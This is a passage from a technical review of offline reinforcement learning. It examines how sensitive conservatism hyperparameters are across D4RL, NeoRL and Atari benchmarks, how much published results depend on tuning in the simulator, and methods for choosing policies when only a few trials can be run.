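| Random | 29.7 → 28.0 | 9.9 → 31.3 | 0.9 → 21.7 |
| Full-replay | 86.8 → 84.5 | 41.1 → 102.9 | 27.9 → 94.6 |
| Medium | 55.2 → 67.5 | 0.8 → 100.3 | −0.3 → 87.9 |
| Medium-replay | 0.8 → 63.9 | 7.4 → 101.8 | −0.4 → 78.7 |
| Medium-expert | 28.4 → 107.1 | 0.7 → 110.1 | 1.9 → 116.7 |
| Expert | −0.8 → 105.2 | 0.7 → 110.3 | 0.7 → 107.4 |

Averaged over the three robots, the extra critics added about 14 points on the random logs, 42 on full-replay, 67 on medium, 79 on medium-replay, 101 on medium-expert and 107 on expert. This is partly because a random policy leaves few actions unfamiliar, while an expert repeats a narrow set. Full-replay logs are also varied, and on HalfCheetah plain SAC was slightly ahead on both the random and full-replay logs. But variety doesn't fully explain the gains, because the extra critics helped more on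 medium-replay logs than on the less varied medium logs.

The score can rise suddenly as the penalty increases. An and colleagues needed no more than five critics on the replay logs. Going from two critics to five raises the penalty from 0.60 to about 1.19 times the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, according to the formula for the lowest of N estimates. Doubling the penalty was therefore enough to raise the score on Hopper's medium-replay log from 7.4 to 101.8.

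Model-based methods can have a similarly narrow range of usable coefficients. In the experiments with a four-legged robot described earlier, the usable values of λ lay within a factor of four.

### How the best value moves from log to log

The CQL variant with the filtered penalty used a separately tuned α for each log:

| Log | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 1 | 15 |
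| Medium | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Medium-replay | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium-expert | 4 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Expert | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The largest α is 300 times the smallest. The two logs with expert data needed a larger α than the other three on HalfCheetah (at least 20 times as large) and Hopper (at least 4 times as large), but not on Walker2d. The Walker2d values stay between 1 and 2 except on the random log, where the value of 15 means little because the policy scored only 4.75 ± 6.2.

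The pattern may arise because, on logs with expert data, an excessive α barely lowers the score, while an insufficient one can lose nearly all of it. In that case, the tuned value will tend to be high but poorly determined. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, every positive α in the sweep scored between 92 and 99, so the listed value of 4 is one of many acceptable choices. The choice of 0.05 for the medium log matters more, because every larger value in that sweep scored at least 8 points lower.

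HalfCheetah needed smaller values of α than Hopper on all five logs, even though its returns are larger. HalfCheetah's expert earns a return of about 12,100, whereas the CQL policy that Kumar and colleagues trained on Hopper's medium-expert log, with a score above 100, earned about 3,600. Reward scale therefore does not explain the difference, because larger rewards would call for a larger α. A likelier reason is that Hopper has one leg and its episode ends when it falls, so it can lose all the remaining reward by taking a single action whose value was overestimated.

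Ensemble sizes also suggest that Hopper is the demanding case. Five critics or fewer were enough on its replay logs, but its other logs needed 200 to 500. The corresponding multiplier on the critics' standard deviation is at most 1.19 for the replay logs and between 2.74 and 3.03 for the others.

In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and gets a reward only on arrival. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes MSG, an ensemble method that gives each critic its own target instead of a shared minimum. MSG performs well on the running-robot tasks with 4 critics but needs 64 for its best results in the mazes. SAC-N and EDAC don't solve the harder mazes.

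An ensemble of critics can perform poorly when the log is very small. In one D4RL task, a robotic hand turns a pen, and the log of human demonstrations has only 5,000 transitions. SAC-N scored 9.5 on this task, while behavior cloning scored 25.8. EDAC, which forces its critics to extrapolate in different directions, scored 52.1. An and colleagues suggest that the size of the log may partly explain SAC-N's low score. With so little data, the critics could easily all estimate the same wrong value.

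CQL's published settings also became stricter on narrower or smaller data. Kumar and colleagues used τ = 10 for the running robots and a stricter τ = 5 for the kitchen and robotic-hand tasks. On Atari games, they used α = 0.5 with the first 20 percent of a learner's experience, a weaker penalty than they used for the smaller samples. These are chosen settings rather than sweeps, so they don't show how much worse another value would have been.

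### Why similar sweeps disagree

*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) recommends α values from 5 to 10, which seems to contradict the very small values in the table. The method adds noise to logged states and trains the critic to favor actions that would lead from the disturbed state back to the next state in the log. It keeps CQL's penalty on the policy's other actions, again weighted by α. In tests of α = 1, 5 and 10 on the medium-expert logs for Hopper and Walker2d, the policy did best at 10, slightly worse at 5 and worst at 1.

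For Hopper, this agrees with the filtered variant's best α of 15 on the same kind of log. The results disagree on Walker2d, where the filtered variant's best α was 1.5, close to the value that worked worst for Jiang and colleagues. The data can't explain this disagreement, but an α of 1.5 need not mean the same amount of conservatism in both methods. One penalty applies only to actions that a generative model can't reconstruct, and the other applies to all the policy's actions, in disturbed states as well as logged ones. Jiang and colleagues' best result was also at the top of their range, so their sweep doesn't show where more conservatism would begin to reduce performance.

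The size of the noise also affects how well the method works. On expert logs for the same two robots, noise of 0.001 worked best and 0.01 worked worst, and with too much noise some or all seeds failed to train well. The recommended upper limit is 0.002 for Walker2d and 0.005 for Hopper. Anyone who uses the method must therefore choose two coefficients without a simulator.

Conservatism made much less difference in search ranking. A system built on CQL learned to rank results in Yahoo's public ranking data, choosing one document for each position and receiving a reward when a simulated user clicked. The experiment covered eleven values of α from 0 to 50, with three runs each. Ranking quality stayed about the same until α was large enough to keep the learned ranking close to the one that produced the logged data.

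The measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Under four models of how users click, the system scored 0.748 to 0.759 with no penalty and 0.765 to 0.767 with the best α for each. The logged ranking scored 0.693, so most of the improvement came without conservatism. Some of the remaining gain may be luck, because the best of ten noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

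Several features make ranking easier than controlling a robot. The system used a discount factor of 0.8, which reduces the weight of an error ten steps ahead to about a tenth, compared with nine tenths at 0.99. The reward for a click is at most 1, so at this discount factor no true value can exceed 5. The current list and the chosen document also fully determine the next state. Overestimated values therefore have less room to compound.

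Implementation can matter as much as the coefficient. An and colleagues reran CQL and scored 86.3 on Hopper's medium-replay log, where Kumar and colleagues had reported 48.6. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, An and colleagues scored 95.0, compared with 62.4 for Kumar and colleagues. These gaps of 38 and 33 points are larger than the 22-point drop caused by an excessive α on HalfCheetah's medium log. One possible cause is the dataset version, since Kumar and colleagues refer to version 0 of a medium Hopper log, whereas An and colleagues used version 2.

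Ensembles give equally inconsistent results. When Kumar and colleagues took the lowest estimate from several critics on the replay log for Hopper, going from 2 critics to 20 cut the overestimate of the policy's value from 15 million to about 2,500, which is still large for a robot whose best episodes earn less than 4,000. An and colleagues scored 101.8 on the same kind of log with no more than five critics. A recommended ensemble size may therefore not carry over even between two nearly identical methods.

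Layer normalization, a common design choice, can act like extra conservatism. It rescales the signals inside a network and limits how extreme the network's outputs become on unfamiliar inputs. With the penalty switched off, adding layer normalization to the filtered CQL variant raised the score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log from 13.4 to 48.6, still far below the 98.8 with a tuned penalty. Removing it from ReBRAC's critic lowered the average D4RL score from 72.2 to 38.0 and the AntMaze average to zero. So an α that suits a critic without layer normalization may be too high for one with it.

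The batch size, which is the number of transitions in each training update, can also change how much conservatism is needed. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) proposes larger batches as an alternative to larger ensembles. On a medium log for a four-legged robot, its method scored 126.1 with 10 critics, while SAC-N scored 121.5 with 50. In the ReBRAC experiments, however, larger batches lowered TD3+BC's average score from 52.2 to 7.9.

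A penalty may also look unnecessary because another one has a similar effect. On most AntMaze logs, the filtered CQL variant also penalized the policy for departing from logged actions. With this second penalty kept in place, setting CQL's α to zero lowered the average score over four medium and large mazes only from 71.9 to 64.8, with scores varying by 15 to 33 points across seeds. On the three HalfCheetah logs, where the variant used no second penalty, setting α to zero more than halved the average. A sweep of one coefficient therefore shows its effect only at the values chosen for the others.

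Changing the rewards can require new coefficients even when the logged behavior stays the same. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) trains ReBRAC with rewards derived from expert demonstrations and tunes the actor and critic coefficients separately for each reward function. TD3+BC learned poorly from these rewards. The paper describes TD3+BC as roughly an untuned ReBRAC, with an actor coefficient of 1 and no critic penalty. But TD3+BC also lacks ReBRAC's larger networks, larger batches and layer normalization, so its poor result can't be attributed to the coefficients alone.

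### Constraints on the policy

ReBRAC's actor and critic coefficients differ greatly in importance. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* removed each penalty in turn, ran each test with four new seeds, and averaged the results over D4RL's running-robot, maze and robotic-hand tasks.

| ReBRAC version | Running robots | AntMaze | Robotic hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
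| Both penalties | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| One coefficient for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |

Removing the actor penalty stopped the algorithm from learning most tasks. Adding the critic penalty raised the average score by less than a point, and so did letting the two penalties have different weights. Someone with few trials can therefore search over one coefficient and lose little performance compared with searching over every combination of two. The critic penalty could still matter on particular logs, since these results are averages.

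The critic penalty looks minor here partly because the other parts of ReBRAC were in place. In the same tests, changing the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 lowered the AntMaze average from 75.3 to 21.0. In a maze with one reward at the end, a lower discount factor may leave too little signal at the start. A practitioner who saw such a poor result could easily blame the conservatism coefficient and use the available trials to tune it instead of the discount factor.

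The D4RL scores of BEAR and BRAC offer indirect evidence on whether support constraints are easier to set than distance penalties. In the scores Kumar and colleagues list, BEAR, which uses a support constraint, averaged 108.2 on the three expert logs, while the version of BRAC with a distance penalty in the policy update averaged 3.4. On the three medium logs, BEAR averaged 39.8 and that version of BRAC averaged 49.3.

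Behavior cloning averaged 113.9 on those expert logs, and a BRAC policy with a large enough coefficient should come close to cloning. BRAC's low scores suggest that its coefficient was too small for the expert logs, even though it did well on the medium ones. BEAR adjusts its penalty weight during training, which may be why it scored higher. But one score per log does not measure sensitivity to the coefficient, and the two algorithms differ in other ways.

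The filtered CQL variant suggests that looser limits may help only modestly. Its filter works much like a support constraint, since it does not penalize actions that the generative model can reconstruct well enough. The cutoff for unfamiliar actions comes directly from the log and needs no tuning, but the best α still varied by a factor of 300, so the filter did not determine how strongly to penalize those actions.

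### What a typical setting gives up

A useful measure of sensitivity compares a setting picked at random with the best of several. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports this comparison for TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC using expected online performance, a measure from Kurenkov and Kolesnikov. It is the expected score of the best policy when some number are drawn at random from all those trained and run in the simulator. With one draw, it is the average over the settings tried.

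The following table compares these results with the other sweeps. For TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC's grid, the two scores are for one random setting and the best of five. The remaining rows give the lowest and highest scores, unless otherwise noted in the last column.

| Method | Setting varied | Values tried | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, filtered penalty | α | 0 to at least 10 | HalfCheetah, medium | 46.5 to 68.3 |
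| CQL, filtered penalty | α | 0 to at least 10 | HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 16.6 to 98.8 |
| CQL | α | fixed at 5, or adjusted with τ = 10 | AntMaze, one medium maze | 21 to 53 |
| Contextual CQL | α | 1, 5, 10 | Hopper and Walker2d, medium-expert | best at 10, worst at 1 |
| CQL for search ranking | α | 0 to 50 | Yahoo data, one click model | nDCG@10 of 0.748 at zero, 0.765 at best |
| SAC-N | number of critics | 2 to 500 | Hopper, medium | 0.8 to 100.3 |
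| ReBRAC | actor coefficient | zero or tuned | all three task families | 11.4 to 72.2 |
| ReBRAC | critic coefficient | zero or tuned | all three task families | 71.5 to 72.2 |
| TD3+BC | α | at least 5 settings | running robots | 49.8 to 67.8 |
| | | | AntMaze | 6.9 to 15.5 |
| | | | robotic hand | 23.6 to 46.4 |
| IQL | its tuned settings | at least 20 settings | running robots | 65.0 to 72.9 |
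| | | | AntMaze | 29.8 to 48.7 |
| | | | robotic hand | 53.1 to 53.9 |
| ReBRAC | actor and critic coefficients | at least 15 settings | running robots | 62.0 to 74.8 |
| | | | AntMaze | 67.9 to 78.3 |
| | | | robotic hand | 44.1 to 57.8 |

Of the last three methods, IQL is the least sensitive to its settings on the running robots and the robotic hand. Tuning barely helped on the hand tasks, where trying five settings gained less than a point over picking one at random. This may be partly because IQL only reweights logged actions, so its worst settings lead to ordinary imitation rather than the collapse that an unconstrained policy suffers.

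In the mazes, IQL is the most sensitive of the three, gaining 19 points from five tries. Kumar and colleagues note that these tasks require combining parts of different recorded routes. With a low expectile, IQL values each position as if the old policy will continue from there, which hides the benefit of switching to a better route. Imitation is also a weaker fallback here, since behavior cloning scored zero on the medium and large mazes in Kumar and colleagues' results.

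Tuning improved TD3+BC by about 9 points in the mazes, less than it improved IQL, because TD3+BC scored zero on both large mazes even when tuned. A small difference between settings can mean that all of them work or that none does, so sensitivity is worth comparing only alongside the scores. ReBRAC scored 67.9 in the mazes with a random setting, more than the 54.7 expected from the best of 20 IQL settings.

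These comparisons also depend on which settings each search included, and the three searches covered different coefficients and different numbers of settings. Adding bad values to a search lowers the average without changing the best result, so a method can look sensitive just because its developers searched widely. IQL's advantage on the hand tasks is probably too large for this to explain. But this could explain its advantage over ReBRAC on the running robots, which is only 3 points when one random setting is tried and disappears when two are tried.

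The ReBRAC paper also compares TD3+BC's default coefficient with a tuned one. TD3+BC averaged 52.2 over the three task families with its original settings and 58.3 after a search over its coefficient. The gain was 8 points on the running robots, 9 in the mazes and 1 on the hand tasks. The default was therefore a fairly good choice on average, and much better than a random one. ReBRAC averaged 72.2, another 14 points higher. Since TD3+BC's coefficient had already been tuned, that difference must come largely from ReBRAC's other changes.

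Using the same rule to set α on every task may work better than using the same value. CQL's automatic version used a τ of 10 on all eight tasks but adjusted α to each log. Compared with a fixed α of 5, its return was 1 percent higher on Hopper's medium-expert log, 6 percent higher on a Walker2d log that mixed random and expert data, 16 percent higher on Walker2d's replay log, and 18 percent higher on Hopper's medium log. The gaps were smaller on the two logs that contained expert behavior, which is also the condition under which a large α did the least harm in the HalfCheetah sweep.

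Among the running robots, the automatic version improved most over the fixed version on Hopper's replay log, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues list a return of 1,866.1 for the automatic version there, identical to its return on the medium log, but in another comparison they give 1,563.2 for CQL on the replay log. The fixed version's return was 1,002.8, so the gain is either 86 or 56 percent. In the two large mazes, the automatic version raised the success rate from 2 to 15 percent and from 5 to 14 percent, so the robot still failed most of the time.

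## How far published results depended on testing in the environment

A published offline RL score usually belongs to the best of several policies trained with different hyperparameters. Researchers trained each policy from the log alone but found the best one by running all of them in the simulator. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov note that many papers don't report the number of settings tried. *From Observation to Intervention*, an October 2026 paper on bus control, calls this selection method common in the literature and used it to choose the hyperparameters for its first experiments.

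### Expected online performance

A practitioner who can run only a few policies should expect a lower return than the published one. Expected online performance, which some of the sweeps above used, measures how much lower. For b randomly drawn policies, it is

θ_b = E[ max( V(π₁), …, V(π_b) ) ]

Here V(π) is the return measured by running π, and b is the online evaluation budget. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov adapted the measure from natural language processing, where *Show Your Work* (2019) plotted expected validation performance against the number of tuning experiments. The best model in its case studies depended on the tuning budget.

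One search is enough to estimate θ_b for every b up to the number of policies. Suppose researchers have run N policies and sorted their returns from V₁, the lowest, to V_N. A random draw returns at most V_i with probability i/N, so b independent draws all return at most V_i with probability (i/N)^b. The best draw is V_i itself with the difference between two such probabilities, which gives

θ̂_b = Σ V_i [ (i/N)^b − ((i − 1)/N)^b ]

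With three policies that return 10, 20 and 60, the estimate is 30 for one draw and about 41 for two.

Independent draws can pick the same policy twice, which makes the estimate too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators by how often each led to a wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions, which suggests that low variance matters more than zero bias for comparing models.

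Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the measure to published results from NeoRL, another offline RL benchmark. The table gives raw returns on NeoRL's Hopper task. PLAS restricts the policy to actions like those in the log, CRR imitates the logged actions to which its critic assigns high values, and BREMEN, like MOPO, learns a simulator from the log.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | 1 policy run | 2 | 4 | 8 | All |
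|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 46 | 78 |

A paper would normally report the last column, where CQL beats cloning by 30 percent. With one policy run, cloning leads by 21 points, a difference too small to mean much. CQL needs more than four trials to overtake the best cloning policy. Its return rises by 60 percent between one trial and thirty, and all of that increase comes from choosing among policies by running them.

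The ranking of other algorithms also changes with the budget. CRR beats BREMEN with a budget of up to four policies but loses to it with eight. On NeoRL's Walker2d task, CQL beats PLAS only up to a budget of nine or ten.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own tests on energy management, stock trading and a simulated industrial plant, trying the same number of settings for CQL, TD3+BC and behavior cloning. Cloning was again competitive when only a few policies could be tested in the environment. This makes sense because cloning has no conservatism coefficient to get wrong, so its typical setting performs closer to its best one.

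The measure counts only the best policy found, so it penalizes a trial that crashes a robot no more than one that performs badly. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits its use in fields such as healthcare and driving. The measure also treats each trial as an accurate measurement of a policy's return, though an accurate measurement may take many episodes.

### Counting episodes instead of policies

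Jackson and colleagues address the second limitation in their 2025 audit. They begin by separating four problems that the literature calls offline RL:

| Setting | Trained offline | Contact before deployment | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | one policy | none | none |
| Pre-deployment selection | several policies | a limited number of evaluations | none |
| Post-deployment selection | several policies | none | switching between policies according to their results |
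| Offline-to-online | one policy | limited interaction | further training on new data |

Many papers describe their results simply as offline RL but tune with pre-deployment selection, testing candidate policies in the environment with no stated limit on the number of evaluations. Their scores don't apply to the zero-shot setting, where someone must choose a conservatism coefficient from the log alone.

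Jackson and colleagues also define a method as an algorithm together with a sampling range for each hyperparameter that is fixed across datasets. Otherwise researchers can choose separate values for each task and in effect propose a new method for each. Under this definition, the CQL variant with a separately tuned α for each of 15 logs would have to search the whole range from 0.05 to 15 on every log, and its score would depend on the number of trials allowed.

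Their protocol simulates such a search with a limited number of episodes:

1. Sample 20 settings from the method's range, train a policy with each, run every policy for many episodes and store the scores.
2. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. Each trial reveals one stored episode score.
3. After each trial, take the policy with the highest estimated return and record its true average.
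4. Repeat with new random picks, 500 times in their experiments, and average the results.

A bandit algorithm divides a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards. The one used here follows the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each policy's average score and selects the policy with the highest total for the next trial. The bonus is larger for policies with fewer trials, so the algorithm keeps testing policies whose low scores may be due to chance.

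Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets covering running robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen and mazes. On five datasets, ReBRAC performed best for at least one number of trials, and IQL did so on four. Neither did well on every dataset, and each lost to other algorithms on some.

Tuning more coefficients did not always require more trials. Jackson and colleagues replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's weighted version, which adds a temperature to the search. The combined method outperformed ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log and one of the hand datasets, it was better even with few trials.

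More trials sometimes made the choice worse. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies, which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. They found a cluster of distractors among the ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper's medium log. While the bandit was running each policy for its first episode, it became more likely to prefer a distractor with every policy it tried.

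For example, suppose a reliable policy always scores 97, while an unreliable one scores 105 in 40 percent of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 66. After one episode each, the unreliable policy looks better 40 percent of the time. With four such unreliable policies, at least one looks better than the reliable policy 87 percent of the time. Running three episodes per policy reduces this to 23 percent, because an unreliable policy's average then exceeds 97 only if it scores 105 in all three.

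Adding candidates can hurt performance when episodes are scarce, and Jackson and colleagues found that the dip in performance deepened with more policies. A practitioner with ten episodes may do better to test three well-separated coefficients three times each than ten coefficients once each.

### The largest tuning study

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten offline RL and imitation algorithms on 114 datasets. Half of the datasets come from continuous-control tasks such as robot running and maze navigation, and half from Atari games. The researchers tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, about 16 million in total.

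Their scores use a different scale from D4RL's. A score of 0 still means a random policy, but 1 means the average return of the logged episodes, whether or not an expert produced them. To summarize many datasets, they use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

Results varied more across hyperparameters than across seeds in 92 percent of 731 algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83 percent after removing outlying settings. Many papers repeat one setting with several seeds to show that a result is reliable, but this leaves out the variation from hyperparameters, which is usually larger.

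The comparison probably understates how much seeds matter, because Omi and colleagues measured seed variation with five runs of a high-scoring setting from each search. Scores can vary much more between seeds at poor settings, as they did in the HalfCheetah sweep with the penalty switched off. Within the best quarter of settings, hyperparameters and seeds caused similar amounts of variation, so fine adjustments help little once a search has found that region.

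In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, while on Atari the best score kept rising throughout the search.

#### Which setting mattered most

For each dataset, Omi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, ignoring its sign. They then ranked the hyperparameters by the typical size of this correlation. In continuous control, the leading setting was often one that controls conservatism:

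| Algorithm | Leading setting, continuous control | Leading setting, Atari |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | conservative-loss threshold (τ) | learning rate |
| ReBRAC | actor coefficient | not tested |
| BCQ | discount factor | learning rate |

ReBRAC's result is consistent with the experiment in which it failed to learn most tasks without its actor penalty. On Atari, CQL's learning rate had a typical correlation of 0.66 with the score, while α had one of 0.14. But the search varied the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 and α by a factor of only 20, so the learning rate had more opportunity to lower the score.

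Rank correlation also misses some effects of conservatism because it only detects whether the score mostly rises or mostly falls as a setting increases. If the score rises to a peak and then falls by a similar amount, as it did for α on HalfCheetah's medium log, the correlation can be near zero even though the setting matters a great deal. These rankings may therefore understate the importance of conservatism coefficients.

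The most influential setting often changed between datasets, even for the same algorithm. In continuous control, the top three settings accounted for 54 to 78 percent of the total correlation, depending on the algorithm. So a practitioner can expect a few settings to dominate but can't be sure in advance which ones.

#### CQL's reversal between domains

CQL came last of the ten algorithms in continuous control but third of five on Atari, where its interquartile mean was 0.91, behind two forms of behavior cloning at 0.99 and 0.95. BCQ was the best algorithm on a set of simple mazes but scored 0.05 on Atari. All the Atari logs came from expert policies, which helps to explain why behavior cloning did so well there.

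CQL's failure in continuous control is harder to explain. On HalfCheetah's expert log, the best quarter of CQL's settings averaged 0.04, barely above random. On D4RL's version of that log, where a score of 100 is expert level, Jackson and colleagues' reimplementation scored 3.3, while Kumar and colleagues had reported 104.8. Omi and colleagues suspected their own code, so they ran the original CQL code on their datasets with the recommended settings or the closest published ones. The original code did about as well as their tuned version.

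The datasets differ from those in the original paper, which may explain part of the gap. Omi and colleagues also cite earlier reproductions that found CQL very sensitive to its hyperparameters, code details and data. Whatever the cause, a user who took a coefficient from the original paper could not count on comparable results on a similar log.

### Whether equal tuning makes comparisons fair

One reply to these audits is that testing on the benchmark does no harm because it helps every algorithm equally, so the scores may all be too high but the best algorithm still comes first.

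Published comparisons have often given some methods more testing in the environment than others. In the Hopper results, CQL was tested with 30 settings and PLAS with 15, and CQL's reported lead was 325 points. With 15 CQL policies instead of 30, CQL's expected return is 2,603 and its lead shrinks to 96 points, so about 70 percent of the reported lead came from the larger search.

Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials would correct this, but some algorithms gain more from those trials than others. Omi and colleagues found that BCQ did better than IQL across 49 datasets when both used settings based on their authors' recommendations, but IQL did better after tuning. Each ranking is correct for the conditions it was measured under, and someone who can't tune needs the first one.

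The choice of test tasks also influences where a method works well. The papers that introduced MOPO, MOReL and a related model-based method, COMBO, tested them only on simulated locomotion. All three ranked sixth or lower out of ten on each of the six non-locomotion datasets in Jackson and colleagues' comparison, and never beat behavior cloning on them, at any number of trials. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to hyperparameters that fit the locomotion tasks too closely.

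The choice of datasets can change which algorithm ranks first, even when tuning is thorough. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 to 15 datasets, about the size of many published benchmarks, from their 57 continuous-control datasets. In 21 to 25 percent of these groups, the top algorithm differed from the one that ranked first on all 57.

The reply holds for a reader who has a simulator and a similar tuning budget. On Atari, the ranking was close to the final one after 10 to 25 settings per algorithm, so the exact budget matters little. In continuous control, the ranking kept changing after the scores had leveled off. A reader with no simulator can see from a table of tuned scores what each algorithm can achieve with a good coefficient, but has no way to find that coefficient.

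### Defaults tuned on other tasks

A practitioner can set hyperparameters for a new task using defaults derived from tuning on other tasks. Omi and colleagues built such defaults for six algorithms. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10 percent of settings from each training task and took the median of each numerical hyperparameter. They computed the median on a logarithmic scale for hyperparameters they had sampled on that scale, such as learning rates. For categorical hyperparameters, they used the most common value.

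They tested the result on 25 tasks that had played no part in building the defaults:

| Settings | Interquartile mean | Average shortfall from a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of d3rlpy, a standard offline RL library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on the task itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults achieved half the gain from full tuning and required no policy runs on the new task. They probably worked because good values often lie in broad regions that overlap between tasks. Depending on the algorithm, 61 to 83 percent of the transferred values fell within the region that held most of a new task's best settings, compared with 33 to 63 percent of the library's defaults. For values drawn at random from the search range, the figure was 52 to 63 percent, so some library defaults were worse than random choices.

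These defaults still depend on online evaluation. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues tested about 200 policies on each training task for 100 episodes each, or 20,000 episodes per task. The practitioner can avoid trials in the new environment only because someone else has already run many in other environments. This works for a new simulated robot because similar simulators exist. A hospital would need other hospitals' treatment policies and reliable measurements of how those policies performed.

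The new tasks may also have been fairly similar to the training tasks. Omi and colleagues elsewhere count each of their 57 continuous-control datasets as an environment, so a held-out task may have shared its robot or maze with a training task. The default for CQL's threshold may also transfer badly to a task with rewards on a different scale, because a median doesn't adjust to the size of the rewards.

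A score of 1 represents the average return in the log, so at 0.70 the typical policy trained with these defaults did worse than the behavior it learned from. Even full tuning only came close to matching that behavior by this measure.

Omi and colleagues used the same data to recommend algorithms from a dataset's features, such as who produced it and how long its episodes are. To test the recommendations, they excluded every version of the target environment from training. The three recommended algorithms included the best one on 63 percent of datasets, while the three that were best on average elsewhere included it on 47 percent. But the method predicts each algorithm's score after tuning, so the user still has to find a good coefficient for the recommended algorithm.

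### Spending a small budget well

If a few trials are possible, drawing candidates at random wastes information. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, choose each trial based on the results so far. They start with an off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimate for every candidate, computed from the log, and combine it with the returns from any episodes that the candidate has run. Each source counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

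y = ( ρ/σ_ρ² + Σr/σ_r² ) / ( 1/σ_ρ² + n/σ_r² )

Here ρ is the OPE estimate, the r values are the returns from n episodes, and σ_ρ² and σ_r² are their respective variances. Suppose the OPE estimate is 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and two episodes with a standard deviation of 10 average 50. The combined value is about 53, so two real episodes far outweigh the estimate from the log.

The method also uses a trial of one policy to update the estimates for others. For each pair of policies, it computes the average distance d between the actions they choose in the same logged states. It then assumes that their returns are correlated in proportion to exp(−d/l), with the length l fitted to the data. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for correlated unknown quantities, uses these correlations to update the estimated mean m and variance v of every policy's return. The next trial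 goes to the policy with the highest m + √(βv), another version of the UCB rule in which a larger β favors uncertain policies more.

This approach suits a search over conservatism coefficients because policies trained with α = 5 and α = 6 will often choose similar actions, so we can learn a lot about one by testing the other. Konyushkova and colleagues also found, on a simulated humanoid, that the returns of policies from the same algorithm changed gradually with their distance from the behavior policy, which is roughly what a conservatism coefficient controls. The number of trials should therefore depend more on how differently the candidates behave than on how many there are.

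The experiments covered nine control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, with up to 256 candidate policies per task and budgets on the order of 100 episodes. After a few episodes, the method had lower regret than choosing by OPE alone or testing the policies evenly without sharing information between them. It also worked with OPE estimates of varying quality.

The rule for choosing trials could be dangerous outside a simulator because it favors policies that might be very good over those that are reliably acceptable. A policy trained with too little conservatism may have an inflated OPE estimate, and it may behave so differently from the other candidates that their trials provide little information about it. Both would cause it to be tested earlier. Someone testing real robots or treatments would need a separate safety limit on which candidates may run.

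Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, use the trials to improve policies as well as to compare them. Each round takes 5,000 steps in the environment: 4,000 to train one policy further and 1,000 to measure the result. After each round, the method fits a straight line to that policy's recent scores and uses it to forecast a future score f with uncertainty s. If the best score so far is v*, the next round goes to the policy with the lowest

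(v* − f) / s

This is the policy that has to beat its forecast by the least, relative to its uncertainty, to set a new record. If the record is 50, a policy with a forecast of 30 and an uncertainty of 25 gets a value of 0.8 and is chosen over one with a forecast of 45 and an uncertainty of 5, which gets a value of 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested this with 16 candidates per task and a budget of a million steps. In the table, 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the best return any candidate could have reached within the budget.

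| Strategy | All tasks | Hopper | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no further training | 16.3 | −0.2 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Best candidate, no further training | 28.6 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 15.8 |
| All training on one random candidate | 64.3 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| Training divided equally among candidates | 63.1 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 22.2 |
| Active selection | 82.3 | 87.2 | 64.6 | 53.6 |

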